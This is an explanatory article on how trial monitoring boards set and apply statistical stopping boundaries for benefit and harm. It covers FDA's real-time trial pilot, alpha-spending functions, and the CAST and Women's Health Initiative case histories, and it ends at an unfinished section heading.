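Thomas Fleming, the lead author of the 2008 paper, also co-wrote the 1987 comparison and chaired LIGHT's board, so much of the evidence for secrecy comes from one experienced statistician and his co-authors. Grant and colleagues listed "open" monitoring among the subjects needing more research. The examples of damage from leaks are convincing, but nobody seems to have tested openness in a well-designed comparison.

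### FDA's real-time trials

In April 2026 the FDA announced that it would receive results from two cancer trials while they were running, AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma and Amgen's phase 1b trial in small cell lung cancer. The FDA agreed with each company in advance on which signals to report. It had already received signals from AstraZeneca's trial through Paradigm Health, a technology company. The FDA planned to choose more early-phase trials for a pilot by the end of August, and it eventually wants continuous trials in every phase of drug development.

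Potter (2026) reports in *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape* that reviewers see only the agreed safety and efficacy data, not the whole trial database. FDA's announcement does not mention comparing treatment groups in randomised trials, so the programme as announced leaves those comparisons confidential to the board. That could change if FDA extends it to large randomised trials. Reviewers would learn little from pooled figures about whether a drug works, but figures by treatment group would give them the data that FDA's own 2024 draft guidance reserves for the board.

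Janet Woodcock, a former head of FDA, told Potter that the programme would be "an extremely modest tool" for special circumstances. Thousands of trials are under way, and FDA has only hundreds of reviewers, who are already overstretched. Investigators already monitor their patients. In a blinded trial, reviewers would lack the context to interpret individual side effects, which monitoring boards already have. Her objection is strongest for large trials that have a board. Faster reporting might be useful in the many early trials that don't have one.

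Other critics worry about what FDA would do with the data. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, ask how FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor that is still blinded, and what would happen if FDA and the board disagreed. They also fear that reviewers would run unplanned analyses and that repeated looks at the data would produce false positives.

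*5 Critical Risks With The FDA's Real-Time Trial Monitoring* (Chew and Hauke, 2026) points out that a data-entry error could look like a safety problem before anyone has checked it. A small company with one drug might feel pressure to tell investors about the signal, and its share price could fall before the error was corrected. Chew and Hauke suggest allowing 48 to 72 hours to verify non-urgent signals. They also want FDA and the sponsor to define signals and set thresholds for them before the trial begins, since FDA had not published the criteria it agreed on with the two companies.

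## Setting a statistical boundary for stopping early for benefit

The board in the imagined pneumonia trial did not recommend stopping at a halfway p-value of 0.03, because it was going to look at the data again. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated how much repeated looks raise the risk of a false positive. Until then, statisticians did not know whether repeated testing became a serious problem after a few tests or only after a very large number. For a treatment with no effect, the three calculated the probability that at least one test would be significant if the growing data were tested at the 5% level at each of several equally spaced looks.

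| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

If each look used only new patients, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 10% after two looks, 23% after five and 40% after ten. The real figures are lower because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

The halfway and final results agree less often than one might expect, though. If 10,000 trials of useless drugs were each tested halfway and again at the end, about 500 would be significant halfway and about 500 at the end, but only about 170 would be significant both times. About 830 trials would therefore produce at least one false positive, which is the 8% in the table. A board that stopped every trial with a significant halfway result would stop about 500 of them, and about 330 of those would not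 have been significant at the end.

The chance of a false positive keeps rising, but more and more slowly, as the number of looks grows. A researcher who kept enrolling patients and testing forever would eventually get a significant result for any useless drug.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. McPherson showed that with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% each time brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also stressed that the trial protocol should state in advance the number and timing of the looks, which are needed to work out how strict the threshold must be.

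### Following the evidence with B-values

To compare possible thresholds, statisticians describe how evidence builds up during a trial, usually with the test statistic Z. Z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the differences that chance alone produces. In the pneumonia trial, the death rates at the halfway point differed by 2.8 percentage points and the standard error was 1.3 points, so Z was 2.15. A Z of 1.96 or -1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

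The information fraction, t, measures progress through the trial and runs from 0 to 1. In this trial, it is the share of planned patients who have completed their 30 days. In a trial that compares how long patients survive, it is the share of expected deaths that have occurred.

Z is awkward to follow over time because its divisor changes at every look. In 1988 Gordon Lan and Janet Wittes proposed following the B-value instead:

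B(t) = Z(t) × √t

Suppose we pair each patient on the drug with one on placebo and take the difference between their outcomes, scaled to have a variance of 1. After n pairs, the sum S of these differences has a variance of n, so Z = S/√n. If the trial plans N pairs in total, then t = n/N, and multiplying Z by √t gives B = S/√N. Because √N is the same at every look, B is a running total of the evidence, scaled so that it equals Z when the trial reaches N pairs.

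The change in B between two looks comes entirely from new patients, so it is independent of everything that happened before. This property is called independent increments. The variance of the change between information fractions s and t is t − s. The change averages zero if the drug is useless. If the drug works, B climbs on average in a straight line towards the Z that the trial's planners expect at the end, which is about 3.24 for a trial with 90% power.

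In the pneumonia trial, B at the halfway point was 2.15 × 0.71, or 1.52. If the second half of the trial went exactly like the first, the final Z would be 3.04, a convincing result. But if the second half showed no difference between the groups, the final Z would be 1.52, and the trial would fail.

Because the increments are independent, a statistician can also calculate the false-positive rate of any plan. The statistician starts with the probability distribution of B at the first look, assuming the drug is useless, and removes the values beyond the threshold, since those trials would stop. The statistician then adds the random change up to the next look, removes the values beyond the next threshold, and repeats this for each later look. The total probability removed is the false-positive rate. In large trials, the same calculation is a good approximation for death rates, survival times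 and average blood pressures, so one set of thresholds can serve very different trials.

### Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto

A stopping boundary is a set of such thresholds, fixed in advance. The table gives three well-known boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%. Each entry is the Z the trial must reach, with the matching p-value in brackets.

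| Share of data collected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.413 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) | 3 (0.003) |
| 40% | 2.413 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.001) | 3 (0.003) |
| 60% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) | 3 (0.003) |
| 80% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) | 3 (0.003) |
| 100% | 2.413 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) | about 1.99 (0.047) |

Stuart Pocock's boundary, published in 1977, follows McPherson's approach of using one threshold throughout, because a given p-value should lead to the same decision whenever it appears. This makes it fairly easy to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. Suppose the pneumonia trial ran to its full 4,400 patients and finished with 264 deaths on placebo and 220 on the drug. The p-value would be 0.034, a success under either of the other two boundaries but a failure under Pocock's. The sponsor would then have to explain to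 doctors why that result had not shown that the drug works.

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, who later chaired the LIGHT trial's board, proposed a boundary that is very strict early on and relaxes as data accumulate. On the B scale, the threshold is 2.04 at every look. A trial that reaches 2.04 early has enough evidence to succeed at the end, even if the remaining patients show no difference. A trial that only just crosses Pocock's threshold at the first look has a B-value of 1.08, so most of the evidence it would need must still come from the remaining patients.

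John Haybittle suggested the third boundary in 1971, and Richard Peto and colleagues popularised a similar one in 1976. The board stops early only if Z reaches about 3, and the final analysis uses nearly the ordinary threshold. Peto's version requires a p-value below 0.001, or a Z of about 3.3. The rule is appealing because it is simple, and its interim threshold is so strict that extra looks add little to the false-positive rate. With five looks, a trial that kept the final threshold at 1.96 would have a false-positive rate of about 5.3%.

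The differences are largest at the first look. Suppose 440 patients in each group have completed their 30 days, and 53 of those on placebo have died. Under Pocock's boundary, the board could stop the trial with 31 or fewer deaths on the drug. Under Haybittle-Peto it would need 27 or fewer, and under O'Brien-Fleming 16 or fewer, which is about 70% fewer than on placebo. Few drugs have effects that large, so an O'Brien-Fleming trial almost never stops at its first look.

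A trial with interim looks also needs a larger maximum size to keep its 90% power, because its final threshold is stricter. For the pneumonia trial, which needs 4,400 patients without interim looks, the approximate figures would be as follows.

| | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping at the first of five looks if the drug works as hoped | 21% | 0.1% | 6% |
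| Maximum number of patients | 5,310 | 4,510 | under 4,500 |
| Average number of patients if the drug works as hoped | 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,450 |

If the drug works as well as the company hopes, a trial using Pocock's boundary reaches an answer with the fewest patients on average. If the drug is useless, almost every trial runs to its end, and Pocock's boundary requires about 700 more patients than O'Brien-Fleming's. Since many drugs fail, sponsors have a financial reason to prefer O'Brien-Fleming. There is also a good medical reason to prefer it, since a very early stop leaves little information about side effects.

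### Spending alpha over time

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks at the data. In practice, boards meet on dates that suit their members, and patients may enrol or die faster or slower than expected. A board that planned to meet at 50% of the data may have 43% or 60%.

In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem by treating alpha, the permitted type I error, as a budget. Before the trial starts, the sponsor chooses a function that gives the total alpha the trial may have spent by each information fraction t, rising from 0 at t = 0 to the full alpha at t = 1. At each look, the statistician subtracts the alpha already spent from the total allowed by that point, then sets the threshold so that the chance of a false positive at this look equals the difference. The calculation uses only the looks so far, so the statistician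 doesn't need to know when later looks will happen or how many there will be.

The usual 5% covers errors in both directions. When the question is only whether to stop for benefit, the trial has a one-sided alpha of 0.025, and boards normally set separate limits for harm. With that alpha, the two standard spending functions are:

- **O'Brien-Fleming type:** α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)
- **Pocock type:** α(t) = 0.025 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

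Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718.

The O'Brien-Fleming formula comes from imagining a board that watches B continuously and stops the trial as soon as B touches a fixed level c. If the drug has no effect, B is equally likely to go up or down after touching c, so half of the trials that have touched c by time t will be above c at time t. The chance of having touched c by time t is therefore twice the chance of being above it at time t. Since B has a standard deviation of √t, the chance of having touched c is 2 − 2Φ(c/√t). Setting this equal to 0.025 at t = 1 gives c = 2.241.

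The Pocock formula is a convenient curve that gives thresholds close to Pocock's. It spends about 30% of the alpha by t = 0.2, whereas the O'Brien-Fleming type spends less than 0.01%.

Suppose the pneumonia trial uses the O'Brien-Fleming type, with one interim look at t = 0.5. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide 2.241 by √0.5, which gives 3.170.
2. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.170 is 0.00076. Doubling it gives 0.0015, the alpha to spend at this look.
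3. Since no earlier look has spent any alpha, the threshold is the value that Z exceeds with probability 0.0015, which is 2.96.
4. This leaves 0.0235 for the final analysis. Allowing for the overlap between the two looks, the final threshold is 1.969, barely above the usual 1.96.

Now suppose two members cannot attend, so the board meets later, when 2,640 patients have completed their 30 days. The information fraction is 0.6, and 2.241/√0.6 is 2.894. The alpha to spend rises to 0.0038, the interim threshold falls to 2.67, and the final threshold rises slightly to 1.981. The delay makes it easier to stop at the interim look because the board has more data, and the overall error rate stays at 2.5%.

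At the actual halfway look, Z was 2.15, well short of the 2.96 threshold. With 132 deaths on placebo, crossing the boundary would have required 90 or fewer deaths on the drug, and there were 101. With a Pocock-type spending function, the threshold would have been 2.157, and one fewer death in the drug group would have been enough to cross it. So the choice of spending function, made before anyone had seen data, could determine whether 1,100 more patients went on to receive placebo.

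The board can also add a look. If it met at t = 0.5 and decided to meet again at t = 0.75, the O'Brien-Fleming type would give a threshold of 2.36 for the extra meeting and 2.01 for the final analysis. The guarantee assumes that the timing of a look does not depend on the results. A board that called an extra meeting because Z was just below the threshold would give the drug another chance at a favourable moment. Lan and DeMets found in 1989 that changing the frequency of looks in this way had little effect on the error rate. Changing the spending function after seeing the results is more dangerous, because the board could pick one whose threshold the current data already cross.

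### When a board overrules a boundary

A boundary applies to one endpoint, but a board also considers other outcomes and the reliability of the data. Suppose the pneumonia trial had reached its halfway look with 90 deaths on the drug and 132 on placebo. The result would have crossed the boundary, but serious bleeding would still have been twice as common on the drug, and nobody would have known whether the survivors were still alive six months later. The board might reasonably want more data before it recommended stopping. It might also doubt the data if, for instance, one hospital had reported most of the difference.

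For these reasons statisticians usually describe boundaries as guidelines. Crossing one gives the board grounds for stopping but does not oblige it to stop.

Continuing past a boundary does not raise the false-positive rate. The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug crosses the boundary at any look, and that chance is the same whether or not the board then stops the trial. If the board ignores the crossing and lets the final analysis decide, the false-positive rate falls. In the two-look design above, using only the final threshold of 1.969 would give a rate of 2.45%. The trial would also lose a little power, since a drug that works might cross the boundary halfway and then fall short at the end. In 2003 Gordon Lan, John Lachin and Oliver Bautista described how investigators who continue past a boundary can recover the alpha spent at that look and use it later, provided they give up any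 claim based on the earlier crossing.

Stopping before the boundary and claiming success makes false claims of benefit more likely. If boards in two-look trials did this whenever Z reached 1.96 at the halfway point, as the pneumonia board could have done, the rate of false claims would rise from 2.5% to about 4%. A board therefore has considerable freedom to continue a trial but very little to stop it early for benefit. It can still stop early for other reasons, such as harm, because the sponsor would not then be claiming that the drug works.

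### The E20 draft

International regulators are drafting a common guideline, ICH E20, that covers these questions. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the US version of the draft. It covers trials whose sponsors plan in advance to change or stop them depending on interim results, but not unplanned changes, such as one that a board proposes after an unexpected finding.

The draft asks sponsors to plan a boundary that controls the type I error and to justify the timing of the looks and the stopping rules, but it does not recommend a particular boundary. It allows the timing to shift so that boards can meet on convenient dates, which spending functions make possible. It also sets conditions that no boundary can capture. A rule for stopping for benefit should typically require highly persuasive results in both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence. Enough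 patients should also be followed for long enough to judge safety. In trials of preventive vaccines, for example, this safety requirement can limit how early a look may take place, or rule out a look entirely.

At 200 patients a month, the pneumonia trial would always have about 200 patients who had enrolled but not completed their 30 days. If the board stopped the trial, these patients' results would still come in and could pull Z back below the boundary. Under the draft, the sponsor should report both the interim analysis and an analysis of all the data, and investigate any change that affects the balance of benefit and risk.

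The draft calls the rules "anticipated" and generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the board overrules them. If a method is valid only when the rule is strictly followed, the protocol should state this. In comments published in the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received* (2026), EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, objected that giving the board a routine role in deciding whether a rule applies makes it unclear how far the sponsor has fixed the design in advance. It also warned that methods that allow such departures may be so conservative that they cancel out the gain in efficiency.

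For O'Brien-Fleming boundaries this drawback is tiny, as the fall from 2.5% to 2.45% shows. The objection is stronger for more complicated designs. For instance, if a sponsor changes the number of patients in response to the interim effect, the type I error can more than double, according to the draft, unless the analysis allows for the change.

*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies also complained about having to justify adaptive designs at all, although the industry generally praised the guideline. EFPIA pointed out that a trial without interim looks may keep giving patients the worse treatment for longer than necessary. The complaint seems fair for trials that only add a standard stopping boundary, since the draft itself accepts that a carefully planned interim look may add only minimal uncertainty.

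ICH endorsed the draft of E20 for public consultation on June 25, 2025, and FDA published its version in September 2025. The American Statistical Association's *Navigating ICH E20* (2026), a workshop session in September 2026, still treated it as a draft, and FDA lists it as not for implementation.

### Should the number of looks matter?

Some statisticians reject the assumption made so far, that a trial with more looks at its data needs stronger evidence at each one. Suppose two companies test the same drug, and each sees 132 deaths on placebo and 101 on the drug after 2,200 patients. Company A planned to stop there, so it reports a significant benefit. Company B planned a second analysis at 4,400 patients, so it needs stronger evidence at the first and has not yet shown a benefit. The companies have the same data and differ only in their plans, and it seems odd that those plans should change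 how strong the evidence for the drug is.

This objection rests on the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence data provide about a hypothesis depends only on how probable the hypothesis makes those data. The 132 and 101 deaths are about ten times as probable if the drug cuts mortality from 12% to 9% as if both groups have a true death rate of 10.5%. This ratio is the same for both companies, and would be the same if the board had looked at the data every day. Francis Anscombe made the objection in a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, and Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at NIH, developed it in 1966.

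Bayesian statisticians combine the ratio with a prior, which is how plausible the benefit seemed before the trial. After the halfway results, someone who had given the drug a 50% chance of working as hoped and a 50% chance of doing nothing should put the chance that it works at about 91%. Someone who started at 10% should now be at about 53%. Bayesians guard against false hopes by using a realistic prior, and the number of looks at the data does not affect the calculation.

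Frequentists reply that a stopping rule is a policy, and the people who rely on a policy need to know how often it goes wrong. A regulator that accepted a significant benefit at either of two unadjusted looks would approve about 4% of useless drugs instead of 2.5%, whatever the likelihood ratio in each case. Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, argues more generally that because conclusions from limited data are uncertain, it is worth measuring and controlling the probability of drawing wrong ones.

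Armitage added a more damaging point. A Bayesian who starts by treating every effect size as equally plausible gets the same 95% interval as an ordinary analysis. A researcher who kept enrolling patients until that interval excluded zero would always succeed eventually, even if the drug had no effect, and would then report a 97.5% probability that it was beneficial (or harmful).

Bayesians can answer this by using a different prior. Laurence Freedman and David Spiegelhalter compared Bayesian monitoring with conventional boundaries in 1989. One option is a sceptical prior, equivalent to having already seen some imaginary patients among whom the drug made no difference. If the imaginary patients amount to a quarter of the planned trial and the board requires a 97.5% probability of benefit to stop, Z must exceed 1.96 × √((t + 0.25)/t). That gives thresholds of 2.94 after 20% of the data, 2.40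 after half and 2.19 at the end. They fall over time, as O'Brien-Fleming's do, but depend only on how much data the board has, not on how often it has looked. The pneumonia board, with a Z of 2.15 at the halfway point, would have continued under this rule too.

Likelihood ratios also give some protection against false positives from repeated looks at the data. If a drug is useless, the ratio in favour of a particular benefit, stated in advance, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the board looks. Tests that are valid at any time build on this fact.

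The likelihood argument seems right that company A's data are no stronger than company B's. But regulators still have reason to consider the number of looks. The company that wants approval usually designs the trial and would also propose the prior, and an optimistic prior can make weak early results look convincing. An error rate is easier to check, because a regulator can calculate how often a plan would lead to approval of a useless drug without agreeing with the company about how promising the drug was. The E20 draft similarly treats frequentist control of the type I error as the common approach and accepts other methods when the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust. A sponsor that chooses a Bayesian design must still limit the chance of a false positive.

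## Setting thresholds for harm and acting on them

A boundary for benefit keeps a company from claiming too soon that its drug works. No company wants to claim that its drug is harmful, so a board can usually act on weaker evidence of harm. Suppose there had instead been more deaths on the drug than on placebo in the imagined pneumonia trial. More participants would die if the board continued the trial and the drug was harmful, whereas future patients would lose nothing if the board stopped it and the drug was merely useless. The board also doesn't have to prove that the drug kills people, because there is little reason to keep giving patients a drug that has almost no chance of helping them. FDA therefore considers it usually appropriate to demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

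Requiring less evidence to stop a trial for harm leads to more false alarms. Repeated looks at the data can produce a false finding of harm as well as a false finding of benefit, and a company may not pay for a second trial of a drug that a board has called dangerous.

A board should sometimes want more certainty. The FDA's example is a trial in which the main outcome seems to be improving while a side effect gets worse, as in the pneumonia trial. Doctors then need a precise estimate of the harm to weigh it against the benefit. A board may also need stronger evidence when doctors already prescribe a treatment widely, because a small, ambiguous result may not persuade them to stop prescribing it.

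### Symmetric and asymmetric boundaries

A symmetric boundary requires equally strong evidence for benefit and harm, while an asymmetric one usually requires less for harm. David DeMets and James Ware published a method for asymmetric boundaries in 1982. The table shows three possible harm boundaries for deaths in the pneumonia trial, which has one interim look at the halfway point. A negative Z means the drug group is doing worse, and the last column assumes 132 deaths in the placebo group.

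| Harm boundary | Chance of a false alarm over the whole trial | Threshold at the halfway look | Deaths on the drug needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type, matching the limit for benefit | 2.5% | −2.96 | 181 |
| O'Brien-Fleming type, more lenient | 5% | −2.54 | 174 |
| Pocock type, more lenient | 5% | −1.87 | 162 |

Allowing twice as many false alarms lowers the threshold by only seven deaths, because O'Brien-Fleming limits are so strict early on. Switching to a Pocock-type limit lowers it by another 12 deaths. Strict early limits are harder to justify for harm, since stopping early spares the most patients.

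The false-alarm rates in the table apply to a drug with no effect on deaths. A drug that worked as well as the company hopes would cross even the most lenient of these limits at the halfway look in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. False alarms about the main outcome therefore mostly affect drugs with little or no benefit. But a drug that saves lives can still set off a false alarm about side effects if, by chance, more of the patients taking it have bleeding.

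### Why side effects are harder to monitor

In the pneumonia trial, 31 patients on the drug had serious bleeding, compared with 14 on placebo. That gives a Z of −2.56, just past the second limit in the table. But the board would also watch for other side effects, such as kidney failure and liver damage. If it tracked ten unrelated side effects, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless drug would set off at least one alarm about 40% of the time.

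The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the outcomes. With ten outcomes, the threshold at the halfway look would be −3.80, and the board would need to see 43 bleeds on the drug instead of 31. This reduces false alarms, but more participants may be harmed before the board acts. A reasonable compromise is to give the one or two most likely harms their own uncorrected limits and require stronger evidence for the rest.

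Rare harms may not show up at all. If the drug destroys the liver of one patient in 1,000, there is a one in three chance that none of the 1,100 patients treated by the halfway point will be affected. Seeing no cases among 1,100 patients only rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 1 in 370. At that rate, there would be about 270 cases if doctors treated 100,000 people.

A single case can still be enough if the reaction is as distinctive as Stevens-Johnson syndrome or agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. But the FDA recommends that boards not routinely review every adverse event individually.

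For harms that also occur naturally, comparing rates between groups is fair only if both groups report them equally well. *Decisions About Early Termination*, by Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues, discusses trials run in ordinary medical care, where staff may see one group more often than the other. The group with more visits may then report more side effects without having more of them. Safety data in these trials can also arrive late.

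Nobody can set a limit in advance for a harm nobody has foreseen. Boards deal with this by reviewing all serious adverse events by treatment group and counting deaths from every cause, and they then have to use their judgement.

That judgement has to include the benefits. Few boards would stop the pneumonia trial over 17 more bleeds when there were also 31 fewer deaths. According to Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* (2025), sponsors often give boards data on benefit only when the boards ask for it. Cytel, which sells statistical services to boards, points out that the sponsor learns from the request that the board is worried about safety. Sending the data every time avoids this.

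### Steps short of stopping

A board can often reduce a risk without ending the trial, for instance by recommending that investigators lower the dose, exclude vulnerable patients or warn participants. In a trial of several treatments, it can also recommend dropping only the harmful one.

These steps have drawbacks. Once doctors hear that the drug may cause bleeding, they can guess that a patient who bleeds is taking it, which weakens the blinding. Excluding patients also means the trial will provide less evidence about them, even though doctors may later give them the drug. A board that isn't sure what it is seeing can instead ask for missing data or meet again sooner. Boards in two large trials used several of these options.

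### CAST

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with a fourfold higher risk of death. In the 1980s doctors increasingly prescribed two drugs that suppress these beats, encainide and flecainide, in the widespread belief that this would save lives. Earlier trials had not shown that it did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), began enrolling in June 1987 to test the two drugs and a third, moricizine, against placebo. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, is the most detailed account of the trial's board.

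The investigators planned a one-sided test, at the 5% level, of whether the drugs prevented sudden death. They did not aim to prove harm, and they thought a board was unlikely to let the trial run long enough to do so. The board met before enrolment began and recommended a stricter level of 2.5%, which requires the same evidence of benefit as an ordinary two-sided test. It also added a symmetric boundary for harm, which it called advisory and did not expect to need.

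To stay objective, the board chose to see the results labelled only as drug X and drug Y. By September 1988, 3 of 576 patients on X and 19 of 571 on Y had died suddenly. The board decided not to find out which drug was which. The trial had recorded only about 5% of the expected events, and its purpose was to study long-term use. The board planned to meet again in six months.

Y was the active treatment. The figures had already crossed the advisory boundary for harm, but they were incomplete. When staff later searched the hospitals for unreported deaths, the September count became 10 against 22, which would not have crossed the boundary. By a rough calculation, the size of Z falls from 3.4 to 2.1. DeMets and Friedman point out that if the board had stopped the trial on the first figures, it would have been in a very awkward position when the evidence weakened.

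This is a good argument against stopping in September, but not against unmasking the groups. A board that knew Y was the active treatment would have had reason to order the search at once and to meet again within weeks.

The trial's coordinating centre, which was tallying the results every month, alerted the NHLBI in late January 1989. On March 2 the board learned which group was taking the drugs and which was taking placebo. It asked for a check of the treatment codes and a search for missing deaths, and it reviewed the results in April. By then, 56 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 assigned to the matching placebos. The board recommended dropping both drugs, although only about 15% of the expected events had occurred. The NHLBI learned of the recommendation the same day and the investigators learned of it the next day. The public warning followed quickly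 because so many patients outside the trial were taking the drugs.

The final count of deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests was 63 among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Summaries such as NEJM Journal Watch (1991) describe all of these as deaths, but the detailed breakdown includes eight patients whom doctors resuscitated, seven of them on the drugs. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, but this turned out to be a poor predictor of survival.

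The moricizine part of the trial continued because few patients in it had died and the trend slightly favoured the drug. But the board recommended an important change to the period before randomisation, when every patient had briefly taken active drugs to see whether they worked. More patients than expected seemed to have died during this period, and without a placebo group nobody could tell whether the drugs were responsible. In the new design, half the patients took placebo for these first two weeks.

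By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly in those two weeks on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The difference did not cross the harm boundary, which was now asymmetric, so the board voted to continue the trial but meet again in three months. By July the count was 15 against 3, and the main part of the trial had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit. The board recommended stopping. Under the original design, the board would have had nothing to compare those deaths with.

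### The Women's Health Initiative

In the 1990s more than one in four US women took oestrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin. They took it to treat menopause symptoms and in the hope of preventing heart disease. Studies comparing users with non-users had suggested hormones might cut the risk of heart disease by 40% to 50%. The Women's Health Initiative, another NHLBI project, tested the combined pill against placebo in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Most were healthy, which made the board especially wary of harming them.

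Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe how the statisticians prepared the board. They showed members imaginary results from about two-thirds of the way through the trial, with different mixtures of benefit and harm, and asked whether they would stop. The members relied mainly on heart disease, the main outcome, and breast cancer, the main expected harm. The statisticians then wrote rules to match:

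- **Stopping for benefit** required a reduction in heart disease that crossed an O'Brien-Fleming limit with a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, plus evidence of overall benefit.
- **Stopping for harm** required any one disease to cross an O'Brien-Fleming limit with a one-sided error rate of 5%, plus some sign of overall harm. Breast cancer had the full 5% to itself, while the other outcomes had stricter limits with a Bonferroni correction.

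The overall measure was the global index, the time until a woman first had any of eight events: heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lungs, cancer of the womb lining, bowel cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. A Z below −1 counted as a sign of overall harm. This would be a weak standard by itself, but the plan used it only after a disease had crossed its own limit. The statisticians considered weighting diseases by severity but could not settle on suitable weights, so in the final version a hip fracture counted as much as a stroke.

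The designers also expected hormones to take years to affect disease, so the main tests gave early events less weight. For heart disease, the weight rose from zero at the start to full after three years, so a heart attack at six months counted a sixth as much as one at three years. But the hormones raised the risk of heart disease from the start, when the test was least sensitive. In 1998, a separate trial in women with heart disease found a similar early risk. After that, at the board's request, the statisticians began adding unweighted tests to its reports.

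By late 1999 the board could see small but consistent increases in heart disease, strokes and blood clots. The global index suggested overall harm, but no disease had crossed its own limit, so the rules did not yet call for stopping. On the board's recommendation, participants received letters in 2000 and 2001 that warned of these risks but gave no figures and did not reveal who was taking hormones. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), the board's own account, says that members deliberated for several years over what to recommend.

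In April 2002 the Z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, past its limit of −2.32. The global index was −1.62. The statisticians added two more months of data before the next meeting, about eight weeks later. The breast cancer result weakened to −2.92 but stayed past the limit. On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early, and the NHLBI's director accepted the advice at the meeting.

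The choice of limits affected which disease stopped the trial. The Z for stroke was −2.33, which would have just crossed the breast cancer limit, but with the correction stroke needed −3.25. On the unweighted test, blood clots in the lungs reached −3.23. The Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators (2002), in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*, gave these rates:

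| Events per 10,000 women per year | Hormones | Placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 37 | 30 | +7 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| Breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +8 |
| Bowel cancer | 10 | 16 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Any event in the global index | 170 | 151 | +19 |

Death rates were almost the same in the two groups. Each woman's added risk was about 1 in 500 per year, which many would accept for relief from severe hot flashes. The global index did not count that relief, because the trial tested whether healthy women should take hormones to prevent disease. For that purpose, even a small net harm is a good reason not to take them.

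### The dispute over age and the 2025 label change

After the results came out, prescriptions fell sharply among women of all ages, and the FDA required oestrogen products to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. On November 10, 2025, the US health department (HHS) announced that the FDA would begin removing references to heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from those warnings. The FDA planned to keep the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body. It has since approved new labels for a first group of six products, and 29 companies have proposed changes.

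HHS criticised the trial because the women were 63 on average, more than a decade past the usual age of menopause, because they took a formulation that is no longer common, and because the increase in breast cancer was not statistically significant.

The criticism about age is the most persuasive. The Writing Group found no notable differences by age and concluded that the results probably applied to healthy women aged 50 to 79. But only a third of the participants were in their fifties, and the trial recorded only 286 cases of heart disease, so it could easily have missed a difference. Even if hormones raised the risk by the same percentage at every age, younger women would have fewer extra heart attacks because they have fewer to begin with. HHS says randomised studies show lower mortality among women who start hormones within ten years of menopause.

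The strength of the evidence on breast cancer depends on the statistical test. The published analysis used an unweighted test, which gave a borderline significant hazard ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.59). The weighted test, which the investigators had chosen before the trial, gave much stronger evidence. It gave later cases more weight because cancers take years to develop. The yearly counts fit that expectation, with 11 cases on hormones and 17 on placebo in the first year, but 34 on hormones and 12 on placebo in the fifth. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that using the unweighted test in the main results left room for doubt.

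*The FDA removes long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports that some doctors thought the process behind the label change was flawed. A panel that FDA commissioner Marty Makary convened in July 2025 had dismissed the 2002 study, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The new labels concern women seeking relief from symptoms, often around the age of 50, so they do not show that the board was wrong to stop a trial of disease prevention in women who were mostly older.

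### ILLUMINATE and the length of the wait

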